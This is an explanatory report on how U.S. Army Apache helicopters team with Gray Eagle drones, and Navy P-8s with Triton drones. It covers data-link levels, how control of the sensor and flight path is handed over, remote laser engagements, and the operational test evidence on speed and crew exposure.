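# Teaming crewed and uncrewed military aircraft: Apache with Gray Eagle, P-8 with Triton, and the move to swarms

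## What crewed-uncrewed teaming is and who does what

Crewed-uncrewed teaming is planned cooperation between an aircraft with people aboard and one or more aircraft without. American documents long called it manned-unmanned teaming, or MUM-T. A drone can stay up for a day and go where a commander would rather not send a crew, while people in the other aircraft and on the ground interpret its sensor data and have the authority to act. The two main examples are American. The Army pairs its Apache attack helicopter with the Gray Eagle drone over land, and the Navy pairs its P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton drone over the sea.

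The Gray Eagle can stay airborne much longer than the Apache. The U.S. Army's *AH-64E APACHE ATTACK HELICOPTER* (2014) lists the helicopter's combat endurance as 2.6 hours, and the Army's *MQ-1C GRAY EAGLE UNMANNED AIRCRAFT SYSTEM (UAS)* lists the drone's endurance as 24 hours. Captain Jeff Meinders, who coached visiting units at an Army training centre in Germany, wrote in the Army's *Aviation Digest* (2014) that the sound of even a distant helicopter can make insurgents run and hide among civilians. A crew that waits out of earshot and watches the drone's video avoids this and stays beyond the reach of enemy weapons.

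Cole Milstead, who helped develop lessons for new Gray Eagle units, pointed out in the same issue that a team of Apaches carries more ammunition than the drone. Apache pilots can also look around them, whereas the drone's camera gives a narrow view that aviators compare to looking through a soda straw.

The Army's official definition is wider than the one above. The retired aviator Mark Taylor quoted it in the U.S. Army bulletin, taking it from a 2013 strategy briefing. It covers soldiers, ground vehicles and robots, and it includes the hoped-for results of "enhanced situational understanding, greater lethality, and improved survivability". This makes it awkward to use for judging a team, since a team that achieved none of these results would presumably still be a team. In practice people have used the term loosely. When Meinders asked maintenance managers what a MUM-T aircraft was, their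 answers varied from person to person.

### The four aircraft

The AH-64E Apache seats two, with the pilot in the rear and the copilot gunner in front. It carries up to 16 Hellfire missiles, along with rockets and a 30 mm gun. The copilot gunner matters most for teaming because they operate the helicopter's sensors and can also operate the drone's through the data link. This radio connection carries video, position and commands.

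The MQ-1C Gray Eagle is a relative of the better-known Predator, with a wingspan of 56 feet. It has day and infrared cameras, a radar that works through cloud and a laser for marking targets, and it can carry four Hellfire missiles. *Gray Eagle Armed Persistence* (Mitani, 2025) gives the manufacturer's figures of 25 hours' endurance and a 29,000-foot ceiling, compared with the U.S. Army's figures of 24 hours and 25,000 feet. Soldiers control the Gray Eagle locally, whereas the Air Force, according to a 2017 Army Times report, flies its Predators and Reapers by satellite from the other side of the world.

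The P-8A Poseidon is a Boeing 737 that the U.S. Navy uses to hunt submarines and ships and to gather intelligence. It has a crew of nine and is armed with torpedoes and cruise missiles (U.S. Navy, 2021). The U.S. Naval Academy's *P-8A Poseidon* lists the crew as two pilots, a relief pilot, five mission crew and an in-flight technician.

The MQ-4C Triton is an uncrewed surveillance aircraft with a 131-foot wingspan, wider than the Poseidon's. *MQ-4C Triton*, a page from NAVAIR, the Navy command that buys its aircraft, gives a ceiling above 50,000 feet, an endurance of more than 24 hours and a range of 7,400 nautical miles. The Navy lists no weapons for it. In TWZ's *P-8 Poseidon Crews Controlling MQ-4C Triton Drones Becoming A Reality*, a Poseidon pilot says the drone often supplies updated positions for "contacts of interest", the ships and other objects that a crew wants to follow.

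### The people

Chief Warrant Officer Dustin Engelhardt, also writing in the U.S. Army bulletin, called "unmanned" a misnomer. A trained crew flies the drone from another location and responds to weather, enemy action and changes of plan. This is why the armed forces speak of an uncrewed aircraft system, meaning the drone with its ground station, data link and operators.

In a Gray Eagle crew, the aircraft commander controls the flight path and a payload operator in the next seat controls the cameras. A mission coordinator deals with the troops on the ground and with the Apaches. *Apache-UAV teaming combines 'best capabilities of man, machine'* (Vergun, 2014), an Army News Service report on a conference of aviators, notes that the soldiers who fly these drones are usually enlisted. When drone and helicopter work together, the air mission commander in an Apache may lead both.

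Many more people support them. In 2014 a division's Gray Eagle company had 12 aircraft and over 120 soldiers, or about ten per drone. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2018), reported on a trial in California in which ordinary soldiers used an extended-range version under realistic conditions. A platoon with four aircraft and three ground control stations showed that it could keep one drone on station around the clock. The testers also found that faults in the ground shelter added to the operators' stress and fatigue. Crews had to share a few uncomfortable headsets and type in most of the mission data that a better system would have loaded automatically.

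Similarly, the U.S. Navy's page *MQ-4C Triton* (2021) describes the drone as "an autonomously operated system" and lists five people for each ground station: an air vehicle operator, a tactical coordinator, two payload operators and a coordinator for signals intelligence, the study of intercepted radio and radar signals. Both can be true because software can do most of the flying while people detect, classify, identify and track what is at sea, the work that DOT&E (2018) attributed to the Triton's operators. The data then go to fleet operations centres and intelligence sites, where analysts examine material from more than one crew's mission but have far more than they can easily get through.

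The last role is that of the commander, who in Meinders's account sits in a distant command post, sees the same scene as the crews, and decides whether to engage because he or she answers for the outcome. Access to the video does not guarantee that headquarters will use it well. Meinders recalled that in the early years they put drone video on every screen and used it mainly to watch their own troops. Someone also has to bring the drone and helicopter crews together to plan, but brigade staffs had not recognised that this was their job. Articles in the bulletin are their authors' opinions and do not set Army policy, but this one draws on a year of watching units train.

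### Five levels of interoperability

NATO's standard for drone control systems, STANAG 4586, defines five levels of interoperability, which describe how much of a drone's capability a helicopter crew can use. The definitions below follow Edition 3.

| Level | What another station can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's sensor data indirectly | A headquarters gets pictures from an intelligence site, which had them from the drone's ground station |
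| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone | An Apache crew watches Gray Eagle video on a cockpit display |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | The Apache's copilot gunner turns the drone's camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the drone in flight, apart from launch and recovery | The Apache crew draws a set of waypoints and sends the drone along them |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | The Gray Eagle's ground crew starts its automatic take-off and landing |

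An AH-64E crew can work at levels 2 to 4. The ground operators always have all five levels, and an Apache pilot who wants one has to ask for it. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Vedder, whose battalion was the first to demonstrate the pairing, said at the conference Vergun covered that such requests are normally for a short time. Pilots usually leave the drone to its ground operators, who do the job well. Milstead also expected pilots to control the drone for minutes and ground operators to control it for hours.

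Definitions differ on whether a higher level includes the lower ones. In Edition 3 the levels are independent, so control of the camera is separate from control of the aircraft. On an older briefing slide, the Federation of American Scientists' *Interoperability Levels*, each level from the third up includes the one below it. Army aviators in 2014 used "level 4" in the older sense, to mean the video, the sensor and the flight path together.

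More important for judging oversight, the scale measures technical control and does not give anyone permission to use a weapon. NATO expressly leaves its member nations to decide how their forces operate. Technical control and permission are easy to confuse because NATO's definition of "payload" covers weapons as well as sensors. Vergun accordingly described level 3 as the point where an Apache pilot can fire the drone's missile. The Apache instructor Steven Frazee, in the U.S. Army bulletin, described the same level as control of the sensor, and an Army psychologist who spoke to Army Times mentioned the weapons under level 4. All three describe what the equipment can pass to the cockpit, but whether a pilot may fire depends on the rules on force and on the commander.

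In May 2014, Frazee's unit in Afghanistan had Apaches that could work with Gray Eagles up to level 4, and its crews had trained to that level in simulators. But an airworthiness order barred anything above level 2 in flight, except at one training centre in California, so the crews tried level 3 with the aircraft on the ground. The Army had withdrawn the restriction by July, which let the crews use the link's higher levels without any change to its design.

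### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a "human in the loop" for an action if it cannot carry out that action until a person approves it, and a "human on the loop" if it carries out the action unless a supervising person stops it.

A Gray Eagle can mark a target with its laser for an Apache's Hellfire missile. This is called a remote engagement, in which one aircraft finds or marks the target and another fires. Someone in the Apache's cockpit still has to fire the missile. In the live-fire training that Frazee described, the crews checked that the range was clear and identified the target before firing.

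A Triton crossing an ocean is an example of the second. According to StrategyPage (2024), a military news site, the aircraft mostly flies a programmed route, and on long crossings people on the ground monitor it without controlling it. An operator stands by to handle anything the programme does not cover.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe human control over individual actions, and a single mission includes many actions. Suppose a Gray Eagle searches a road ahead of an Apache. It flies between waypoints automatically, and its aircraft commander steps in only if something looks wrong. Its camera turns to a stored location at each checkpoint while the payload operator supervises the search and takes over when something needs a closer look. If they find a target, nobody fires without approval. An official who promises "a human in the loop" for this mission therefore needs to specify which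 action they mean. A human on the loop can stop a problem only if they notice it in time and have a working data link.

### From scout helicopters to control from the cockpit

Army attack battalions used this tactic before they had drones, pairing the Apache with a light scout helicopter, the OH-58. The OH-58's crew looked for targets, and the Apache provided the firepower. Taylor served in four such battalions and saw the new teams as the same tactic with a different scout. The Army first put its drones under military intelligence and moved them to the aviation branch only in 2006. By Milstead's account, Predators mostly searched for Scud missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the division that marched on Baghdad had so few drones of its own that its soldiers often found enemy forces by running into them. One aviator recalled at the 2014 conference that a year after the invasion,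 crews were flying with drone operators in the back of Black Hawk helicopters.

Next, the AH-64D and OH-58D got live drone video in the cockpit, and the AH-64E added control of the drone's sensor and flight path. The AH-64E and Gray Eagle were first used as a team in Afghanistan on 12 May 2014, when one Hellfire hit its target. Frazee called it a combat first, though the target was on a training range. By then the Army was retiring its OH-58D Kiowa Warriors and giving their scouting work to Apaches with drones. An Army spokesman told Army Times in 2017 that crews had used the pairing in Iraq and Afghanistan "with great success", but the article gives no figures. In an aviation plan for 2015 to 2024, the Army's training and doctrine command (TRADOC) asked for crewed aircraft that could also launch and recover drones, which is level 5, but the AH-64E only goes up to level 4.

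The Navy intended the Poseidon and Triton to work together from the start, but control from the cockpit has come more slowly at sea. The Triton has deployed to Guam, Sicily and, since late 2024, the Middle East, but its orders still pass through a ground centre. TWZ reported that Boeing and Northrop Grumman, which build the two aircraft, have shown a Poseidon operator sending a task directly to a Triton only in a laboratory, with a simulated drone.

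The Army's drones are getting smaller and more numerous. Boeing's *AH-64 Apache* (2026) describes work to reduce the load on Apache crews who will use launched effects, the Army's name for small drones released from aircraft or vehicles to scout, jam, decoy or strike. The helicopter's next software version had passed key flight tests by April 2026 but still needed verification before units could receive it. Some units have started with simpler drones. AVweb's *Army Aviation Brigade Expands Drone Integration* describes soldiers of the 3rd Combat Aviation Brigade learning to print drone parts in the field and to assemble and test small drones. The brigade pairs such drones with its helicopters for reconnaissance.

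## Connecting an Apache to a Gray Eagle and taking control

What an Apache crew can do with a Gray Eagle depends first on the helicopter's data-link equipment. The US Army has introduced four such systems since 2009. Chivers described the first three in *When New Technology Outpaces Current Systems* while serving as a warrant officer in a battalion that used two of them. Van Riper (2014), then the Army's product manager for Apache sensors, wrote about the second and third in *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability*. The War Zone's *This Is What The AH-64 Apache’s New Extended Rotor Mast Does* covers the newest.

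| Equipment | Helicopter | What it added | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| VUIT-2 (2009) | AH-64D | Live drone video in the cockpit, which the crew could pass to troops on the ground | Hard to operate |
| MUMT-2 (2012) | AH-64D | Video in more radio bands, shared between helicopters | No control over the drone |
| UTA (tested 2012) | AH-64E | Control of the Gray Eagle's sensor and flight path | No video from aircraft using other radio bands |
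| MUMT-X (tested 2019) | AH-64E Version 6 | Control of several drones at once, and reception in the other bands | Takes up the radar's place on the mast |

VUIT-2 showed Apache crews a drone's video but gave them no way to talk to its payload operator. Major Michael Humble, who took over eight Apaches with this equipment in Iraq in 2009, wrote in Aviation Digest (2014) that he found the video "basically useless" for that reason. His crews had to go through a headquarters that could reach the operator by text chat, and the delay made it nearly impossible to hand over a target in real time.

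With MUMT-2, only one helicopter in a team needs the drone receiver, because it can relay the drone's video to its wingman and to troops with a portable terminal. It can also relay the picture from its own sensor. According to DOT&E's *Lot 4 AH-64E Apache Attack Helicopter Follow-on Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2014), a crew can use the relay to get confirmation from the ground that a target is the enemy, and clearance to fire.

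The UTA is a two-way radio link with a directional antenna in a round housing above the rotor. Van Riper gave its range as more than 50 km. It let Apache crews control a Gray Eagle, but it could not receive video from older Army drones or from the other services' surveillance aircraft, which Chivers called a "significant degradation". His battalion asked for the older receivers back so that its new AH-64Es could receive the same video its AH-64Ds had.

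MUMT-X restores those bands and can control the Army's smaller Shadow drone as well as the Gray Eagle. In the 2019 operational test, however, DOT&E found that MUMT-X worked no better than MUMT-2 when crews could get a connection. An Apache cannot carry both its radar and MUMT-X on the mast, so a battalion has to divide its 24 helicopters between the two. A commander who wants to control a drone then has to send a helicopter fitted with MUMT-X. The War Zone reported a plan to put MUMT-X on 15 of the 24.

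### From settings to a picture

At the start, the ground crew has full control of the Gray Eagle, and its aircraft commander is responsible for flying it safely. The Apache crew loads technical settings before take-off. In Aviation Digest, Captain John Bolton, who wrote about using MUMT-2 in Afghanistan, advised units to store presets for the aircraft they expected to work with. A crew can then select a drone and quickly get a "handshake", a working video and data link, without typing in settings during the flight.

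Someone has to collect those settings from other units and services. In Chivers's battalion, the intelligence section compiled contacts and technical data for every aircraft in Afghanistan that might send the Apaches video. The crews still took six weeks in 2015 to use the equipment successfully, with an Air Force Reaper. Stephen Spicer, whose company HII makes a simulator for this task, said in Shephard Media's *I/ITSEC 2022* that receiving drone video is harder than dialling in a radio and takes repeated practice.

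The drone's operators need practice too. When Steven Frazee's unit met a Gray Eagle unit in Afghanistan in May 2014, the operators had never trained to link with an AH-64E. Frazee attributed this to a training process that drew heavily on the Air Force's Predator course. The crews started with the aircraft on the ground and received the video on the first attempt.

Along with the video, the Apache may receive metadata that includes the drone's position and camera direction. The helicopter's computer uses this to show on a map where the camera is pointing, and the crew can turn their own sight to the same place. Some aircraft send only video, which the crew has to match to the ground by eye. Bolton thought video was still safer than map coordinates alone. In mountains, a slight error in elevation can shift a location by more than 300 metres and point the sight at the wrong hilltop.

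Van Riper described a 2013 test in California in which a Gray Eagle sent video to an Apache over 100 km away. The Apache's crew used the video to coordinate artillery fire without leaving their assembly area. When an Apache crew only watches the video, the payload operator on the ground still aims the camera and the aircraft commander still flies the drone, so the crew has to ask if they want to see something else.

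### Taking the sensor

The Apache crew needs approval from the ground crew to take control of the sensor. Frazee's crews needed several attempts because they had to establish the link and receive the approval in the right order. They also found that controlling the camera takes a much stronger signal than watching its video, because more data passes over the link.

DOT&E had seen a similar pattern in the AH-64E's first operational test in 2012. Crews consistently received the Gray Eagle's video but had some difficulty getting and keeping control of its sensor. DOT&E recommended that the Army find out why the link was dropping out.

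Once the ground crew hands over the sensor, the Apache's copilot gunner aims it with the same hand controls that work the helicopter's own sight. One cockpit screen can show the drone's video while the other shows a map of the same area. The copilot gunner can also use the drone's laser to mark a target. Only the ground station can control the Gray Eagle's radar. The ground crew's aircraft commander still flies the drone and so remains responsible for keeping it clear of terrain and other aircraft.

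### Taking the flight path and handing it back

Controlling the flight path gives the Apache crew more responsibility, although they direct the Gray Eagle by waypoints and do not steer it by hand. The ground crew must first agree to give them this control. Cole Milstead explained in Aviation Digest that the route must stay within a "safe area volume", which is airspace approved beforehand. The drone's crew and the brigade's airspace staff help arrange it before the mission, which is one reason to include the drone's crew in planning.

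An Army engineer quoted in *Unmanned aircraft soar with new capabilities for Apache teaming* (Hawkins, 2014) described the ground station as passing "supervised control" to the Apache. This suggests that the ground crew keeps watching the drone and can step in, which fits Vedder's point that ground operators keep all five levels. But Hawkins did not explain who would be responsible for a collision while the Apache was directing the drone. Before the flight, the two crews need to agree on who will watch for other aircraft and who can order the drone to turn back.

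The Apache crew must eventually return control of the sensor and route to the ground operators because it cannot land the drone. Vergun reported that the two crews train together so that control passes smoothly in both directions. The Army has also revised the technical standards for this exchange. According to the U.S. Army (2026), the newer standards have a "more robust handover process" that allows one station to work with several aircraft at once.

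### The drone's missiles

Sources disagree about whether an Apache crew can also fire the Gray Eagle's missiles. AIN's *Latest Apache Helicopter Controls Unmanned Aircraft* and FlightGlobal both reported that the UTA lets the crew control the drone's sensors and weapons. The two reports may share a source, since both cite the same Army product manager on other points. Vedder also told the 2014 conference that an Apache pilot could launch the drone's missiles. The War Zone made the same claim about MUMT-X.

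The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, is the most authoritative source here because it evaluated the equipment and reported to Congress. DOT&E defined the "payload" that a crew controls at level 3 as the sensor in its account of the 2012 test. Its 2014 report said an AH-64E crew could receive video from a Gray Eagle, locate and store targets, use the drone's laser and reposition it, but did not list firing its missiles. Hawkins, writing for the Army in October 2014, said the Army planned to let crews fire the drone's weapons from the cockpit "eventually".

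Apache crews therefore probably could not fire the Gray Eagle's missiles with the equipment they had in 2014, despite Vedder's remark. It is less certain whether they can with MUMT-X. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army chooses L3Harris for avionics to enable the AH-64E Apache helicopter to control two kinds of UAVs* mentions only sensors and flight paths.

The Army has since come closer to doing it. *Accelerating Drone Dominance with Rapid Test and Evaluation* (Barnett, 2026) describes a test in which an Apache in an Alabama hangar took control of a Gray Eagle launched at Dugway Proving Ground, in Utah. The Apache's operators marked a target with a laser and fired a missile, which presumably came from the drone, since the helicopter was indoors. This was a proof of concept over a test network, so it does not show that a unit in the field could do the same over the helicopter's own radio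 link.

### Watching or taking control

The main argument for taking control of the sensor is that some targets are hard to describe. Milstead gave the example of telling someone to find "the white taxi" in a city full of white cars. A copilot gunner who controls the drone's camera can point it at the right car. The Apache's sight can also turn automatically to whatever the drone is marking with its laser. Van Riper said that crews were using the drone's sensor as their own weapon's line of sight when calculating how to hit a target.

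Milstead's other reasons for taking control concern the ground station. The drone may be too far away or behind a mountain, an enemy may jam the link, or the satellite connection may fail or respond too slowly. A division also had only six ground stations for its 12 Gray Eagles. In some of these cases, the Apache would have control because the ground crew could not communicate with the drone, so nobody on the ground could supervise it. The Apache crew would then be responsible for the drone's safety as well as their own, at least until the ground station reconnected.

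Controlling a drone also takes attention, as does just watching its video. Humble observed a task force at an Army training centre in 2012 and found that junior aviators quickly became overwhelmed when they added drone video to the sensors they were still learning to use. Senior aviators used the video while searching but were less willing to use it during an attack. Vedder was more optimistic, saying his pilots worked comfortably with the drone's operators after eight hours in a simulator and four hours of live training. Unlike Humble, he was describing his own battalion, and neither reported a measurement of workload.

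Boeing's business development manager Mike Reese told Defense Daily that the Apache's Version 6.5 software makes teaming easier and "takes some of the button pushes out of the sequence". This would help a crew set up the link, but someone would still have to watch the drone's picture while flying and fighting in the helicopter.

There is also a case for leaving the camera with the Gray Eagle's payload operator. Milstead thought the payload operator and aircraft commander could coordinate more easily because they sit side by side. He wanted the aircraft commander to keep control of the flight path almost always because of airspace limits. An Apache pilot at the conference Vergun covered praised ground operators for "not chasing every shiny object". Milstead, drawing on his experience training operators, reported that few liked the idea of an Apache crew taking over.

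Good communication with a drone's operator can give a helicopter crew much of the benefit of taking control. The task force Humble watched in 2012 could talk directly to the payload operator through a radio relay on its Shadow drone. When the helicopters left to refuel, their crews asked the operator to keep watching a possible target and followed the video until they returned, without having to control the camera themselves.

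The 2012 operational test provides some support for the value of watching drone video. Five AH-64Es and five older Apaches flew 28 missions against a live opposing force, some with a Gray Eagle and some without. DOT&E reported that AH-64E teams with useful drone video found and engaged targets from farther away than the older helicopters did, and succeeded more often. But the AH-64E was also a better helicopter, so the video may not explain the whole difference. The published summary also does not separate missions in which crews took control of the drone from those in which they only watched its video.

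Most of the evidence suggests that Apache crews have watched drone video rather than controlled the drones. Bolton's task force launched Apaches more than 45 times against suspected weapons caches with equipment that could only receive video. Chivers's battalion had AH-64Es designed for control, but it succeeded in 2015 using the older receiver and an Air Force drone that it could not control. Shephard Media's *MUM-TX ready for fielding on Apache Echo models*, published before the planned introduction of MUMT-X in 2020, reported that the Army's Apaches were still operating at level 2. These accounts do not give the hours spent at each level, and they contain little about what crews have done since MUMT-X arrived.

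### When the connection fails

A blank screen is the easiest failure to notice, but the crew may not be able to fix the cause in the air. Only two of the six Apaches in Humble's example could receive drone video, so a team could take off without either of them. Ground troops sometimes lacked the antenna needed to receive video from the helicopters. Mismatched radios can also require work well before a mission. AIAA's *US Army Performed Crewed, Uncrewed Teaming Tests with AH-64 Apache, Two UAVs* (2021) reports that an Apache, a Shadow and a Gray Eagle needed radio software changes before they could work together in a 2020 test.

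Losing control of the sensor can be harder to spot. Video needs less signal than control does, so a crew may still have a clear picture after it can no longer move the camera. Because a live picture is poor evidence of control, it is safer for both crews to say aloud who has the sensor and who has the flight path each time either changes hands. This matters most if the link drops during a handover, when each crew might think the other is in charge.

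Crews may also give up on the drone and continue the mission without it. Humble saw crews try to fix a faulty link and then carry on as an ordinary helicopter team. In one live-fire exercise, a Shadow marked a target for an Apache's missile. The Shadow's radio relay then got stuck transmitting on the helicopters' shared frequency, and the Apaches marked the targets for their remaining shots themselves.

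## Finding and engaging a target with an Apache and a Gray Eagle

Once the link works, the two crews can use it to find and attack a target. Steven Frazee's article in the U.S. Army bulletin gives the fullest published account of an AH-64E and a Gray Eagle doing this. It describes a missile shot by the 1-229th Attack Reconnaissance Battalion on 12 May 2014. The target was on a range, so nobody had to decide whether a person was an enemy. The article is therefore better evidence of how the crews worked together than of how they would identify a target in combat.

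### The shot of 12 May 2014

The battalion's pilots had prepared with 40 hours of classes and 18 hours in a simulator, ending with a mission against an enemy with sophisticated air defences. They had not practised with a real Gray Eagle, because their brigade in Washington State had none nearby with the right data link. On 8 May, two Apaches and 20 people from the battalion moved to a base in western Afghanistan to train with a Gray Eagle unit.

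The two units described targets differently. The drone's operators worked with several services and used a nine-line message meant for close air support. Apache crews mostly support Army ground troops and used a five-line message. The units agreed on a simplified procedure based on the five-line message, so that each crew knew what the other would tell them and in what order. They then practised pointing out targets to each other and confirming that both were looking at the same thing. They also used a simulated missile shot to check that the Apache's map showed the right safety zone for a missile guided by another aircraft's laser.

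On the last night, the Apaches took off without the drone's check-in details, as they might on a real mission, and worked out its position on the way. The drone's operator handed over a first target for the 30 mm gun, then passed a five-line message for a missile shot. The Apache crews checked that the range was clear, identified the target and fired one Hellfire, calling "Rifle" to tell the operator they had launched it. The missile flew for 19 seconds and hit the target directly.

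Because of the airworthiness order then in force, the drone's own operator had to aim its camera throughout. Frazee credited the result to the working relationships the crews had built that week and concluded that units needed to train with real aircraft. He called the engagement quick but did not report how long it took from finding the target to firing, or how long an Apache team would have needed alone.

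### The human decisions in a mission

The first step in an operation is deciding whether the helicopter crew gets a drone. Gray Eagles were in demand for other missions during the battalion's 2014 deployment, and Breaking Defense reported that Apache crews needed permission from a higher headquarters to use them. The battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Pat Davis, told Breaking Defense that "it all depended on who showed up". Sometimes the helicopter and drone crews made contact only after both aircraft were over the area, so they had little chance to plan what to look for.

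During the search, the payload operator decides where to point the camera and what to examine more closely. DOT&E's *MQ-1C Gray Eagle* (2012) reports that in the drone's main operational test, held in California that summer, the camera was effective at detecting and recognising targets, but the Army had not taught the soldiers the fundamentals of reconnaissance. That gap limits the camera's usefulness, because an operator also needs to know where an enemy is likely to hide.

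Recognising a vehicle is also easier than establishing that the people in it are hostile. In the Apache's 2014 operational test in Florida, soldiers playing the enemy hid among non-combatants. One Apache crew followed an unmarked truck for more than 10 km until the man they suspected got out and began to set up a mortar. According to DOT&E, the crew sent video from the helicopter's own sight to the operations centre, received permission to engage and used the gun. A Gray Eagle could have followed the truck for far longer.

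Once the drone's operator has found something, the Apache crew has to decide whether it and the operator are looking at the same object, which depends as much on clear speech as on video. In the 2012 test, operators could not adjust the volume of any radio in the ground station, and air traffic control calls often drowned out the tactical ones. Troops with portable terminals generally could not get clear, reliable video from the drone either, so the people closest to a target might have been unable to check what the drone's crew thought they had found.

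The commander then gives or refuses permission. Meinders thought live video would help because a command post could authorise actions that would otherwise take an unrealistically long time to approve. Frazee did not mention a commander's approval for the shot on the range.

In a remote engagement, the crew marking the target has to keep the laser on it until impact, because a laser-guided missile homes on the laser's reflection. For those 19 seconds in May 2014, the missile depended on a drone operator on the ground as well as on the helicopter crew that had fired it. The two crews need to agree beforehand who can call off an attack, and what the operator should do if someone walks into view after launch.

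After an attack, someone has to judge whether it destroyed the target, whether to fire again and whether it hurt anyone else. The Gray Eagle can stay to observe the results. Operational tests give crews little practice at judging the damage, since in the Florida test instruments calculated the hits and set off smoke on any vehicle they recorded as destroyed. In combat, crews have to rely on the video and any reports from nearby troops.

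### When the Apache does not fire

An Apache crew can also find a target for someone else's weapon. In the California case that Van Riper described, the crew directed artillery from their assembly area, using video from a Gray Eagle over 100 km away. This kept them about as safe as an Apache crew can be during an attack. But they were doing an artillery observer's job, which someone without a helicopter could presumably have done with the same video and a radio. The case is therefore stronger evidence that the video was useful than that the helicopter was.

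Van Riper, the product manager for the equipment, did not report who approved the artillery fire, how long it took or how often crews tried it. The date is also uncertain. He placed the event in operational testing in 2013, but DOT&E described Apache operational tests in 2012 and 2014 and none in between. He may have meant the 2012 test, when a Gray Eagle flew from an air base about 130 km from the training centre.

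In October 2020, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, the pilot of an Apache took control of the camera on a Shadow drone and used its laser to mark a target on the ground. A Gray Eagle more than 15,000 feet above the target hit it with a Hellfire missile. A few days later the three aircraft did it again with a small glide bomb.

The U.S. Army did not report whether the Apache's pilot or the drone's own operators commanded the Gray Eagle to fire, which anyone judging human control over the weapon would need to know. The Army's article quotes engineers from the test centre and from the companies that make the two drones. The firings showed that three aircraft could share one attack, but they were demonstrations on a closed range, where the crews did not have to determine whether the target was hostile.

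The 2012 Gray Eagle test provides somewhat better evidence that shared attacks work. Crews fired eight Hellfires, six of them in shared attacks, in which either the drone or an Apache marked the target and the other fired. All eight hit. The sample is small, but the count comes from the Pentagon's test office and includes every missile fired in the test.

### The Apache's own sight or the drone's laser

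An Apache can also find, mark and attack a target without help. The table compares this with a remote engagement in which the Gray Eagle marks the target.

| | Apache uses its own sight | Gray Eagle marks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the crew | The helicopter needs a clear view of the target, so people there may see or hear it | The helicopter can stay behind a hill or out of earshot |
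| Time taken | One crew does everything, but has to start searching when it arrives | The search can start before the helicopter arrives, but two crews have to agree on the target |
| Identification | The crew can look around, but often cannot stay for long | The drone can watch for hours, but through a narrow view from high up |
| Dependence on the link | The crew can fire without one | The crews need contact with each other, and the ground station needs its link to the drone |

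Pilots at the 2014 conference that Vergun covered described several ways to use the second method. One was to wait behind a mountain while drones went forward, then fire missiles over the top. Another was to sit in the helicopter on the flight line until the drones had searched the area, which saved fuel and kept the crew out of danger. A pilot of the Kiowa Warrior scout helicopter said of his combat missions that "the enemy let us get that close".

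Davis, who had commanded both Kiowas and Apaches, thought the choice between a helicopter and a drone depended on the mission. People aboard a helicopter could understand a situation better by "seeing it, smelling it, hearing it", whereas a drone could stay unnoticed at 10,000 to 15,000 feet.

The two methods also provide different checks against mistakes. If the Apache crew and the commander both confirm a target from the drone's video, three sets of people have looked at it, but all from the same angle and through the same camera. A shovel that looks like a rifle to one of them may look like a rifle to all of them. The Apache's own sight would provide a separate view, but the helicopter would have to come out from behind the hill to use it, losing the full protection of a remote engagement.

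### Speed

Army officers have often claimed that teaming shortens the time to fire. Major General Mike Lundy, who then commanded the Army's aviation centre, wrote in the bulletin that it reduced the time needed to identify, clear and mark targets. Van Riper wrote that the AH-64E's link was "significantly reducing sensor-to-shooter timelines", meaning the delay between finding a target and attacking it. In its article on the Dugway firings, the Army also claimed that crews could engage faster, but none of these three accounts gave a time.

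The claim is plausible, since a crew that has watched a target on the way can arrive knowing where to look. The closest measurement is from the 2014 Florida test, although it concerned a different kind of help. Three Apaches flew 22 missions, some with Link 16, a data network that put the locations of suspected targets on the crew's display. Crews with this information found the first target 18 minutes sooner when there were few in the area, but it made no difference when there were many, because large formations were easy to find anyway.

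DOT&E warned that the 18 minutes might be optimistic, because the testers had produced the locations from the vehicles' actual positions. They also added some false locations, and crews often complained afterwards that these caused confusion and wasted time. The information had no detectable effect on whether missions succeeded. If drone video works similarly, it should save the most time when targets are few and hard to find, and it could slow crews down when the operator is mistaken. Even then, the saving would be in search time, as the test did not measure the time between identifying a target and firing at it.

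Preparation can also use up the time that a team saves later. Starting a Gray Eagle ground station in 2012 took 191 checklist steps and up to two hours. An operator who set up the satellite link in the wrong order had to start again and could lose another 45 minutes. DOT&E's *AH-64E* judged that teaming had "limited" effectiveness in the Apache's 2019 operational test. Sharing video required "exacting pre-mission coordination" across several organisations, and the procedures were still immature. A team that has done this work beforehand may well fire sooner than an Apache alone, but this seems less likely for two crews who meet by chance over the target.

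### Exposure

The evidence that teaming protects crews is better, though it mostly concerns distance. DOT&E's *Apache* reported longer ranges from the 2012 test, but only when the drone's video contained "actionable intelligence". Those ranges show the benefit of good video, but they exclude missions in which the drone found nothing useful, so a crew can't expect them every time. An earlier DOT&E report, also titled *Apache*, covered a 2009 trial with a stand-in for the Gray Eagle. The team completed nine of 12 missions, and DOT&E credited the drone with giving crews a better picture from "remote and secure locations". It did not publish a comparison with crews who had no drone.

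Staying farther from the enemy does seem to make the Apache safer. In the 2014 test, soldiers with simulated shoulder-launched missiles "shot down" an Apache twice after pilots strayed into range. Crews also cannot always rely on being warned. In 2012 the radar warning receiver gave so many false alarms that pilots ignored their warning systems or turned them off.

Better onboard sensors can also let an Apache engage from farther away. In 2019, the newest Apaches engaged targets at longer range than the previous version, even though both had trouble working with drones. The newer helicopters had a better daytime camera and a sensor that located enemy radars from their signals. They found and engaged those radars at 4.5 times the rate of the older helicopters, which stayed low for safety and often failed to find the radars.

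The Apache crew also benefits only if the Gray Eagle survives. DOT&E concluded in 2012 that it could not survive against medium or strong air defences. At its normal altitudes, people could see and hear it, and modern shoulder-launched missiles and enemy radars could detect it. In the simulator mission they flew before Afghanistan, the 1-229th's pilots had to protect the drone from such defences as well as use it to attack. If they lost it, they would have to approach the target themselves or give up the attack.

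### The record in combat

The 1-229th's deployment shows how limited the pair's use in combat was at first. Davis said drones had helped his Apache crews in about 60 percent of their direct-fire missions, but these were mostly small drones, and the crews usually talked to the drone operators by radio instead of watching the video in the cockpit. He said his crews had sometimes taken control of a Gray Eagle's sensor but had directed its flight path only in training before they deployed.

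In AINonline's *Apache 'Guardian' Earns Praise In Afghanistan* (2014), an Army colonel said the battalion was working with Gray Eagles as much as it could "to practice". Lieutenant Colonel Tal Sheppard, who managed the Apache's production and fielding, said the following year that the battalion had had too little access to the drones to make full use of them.

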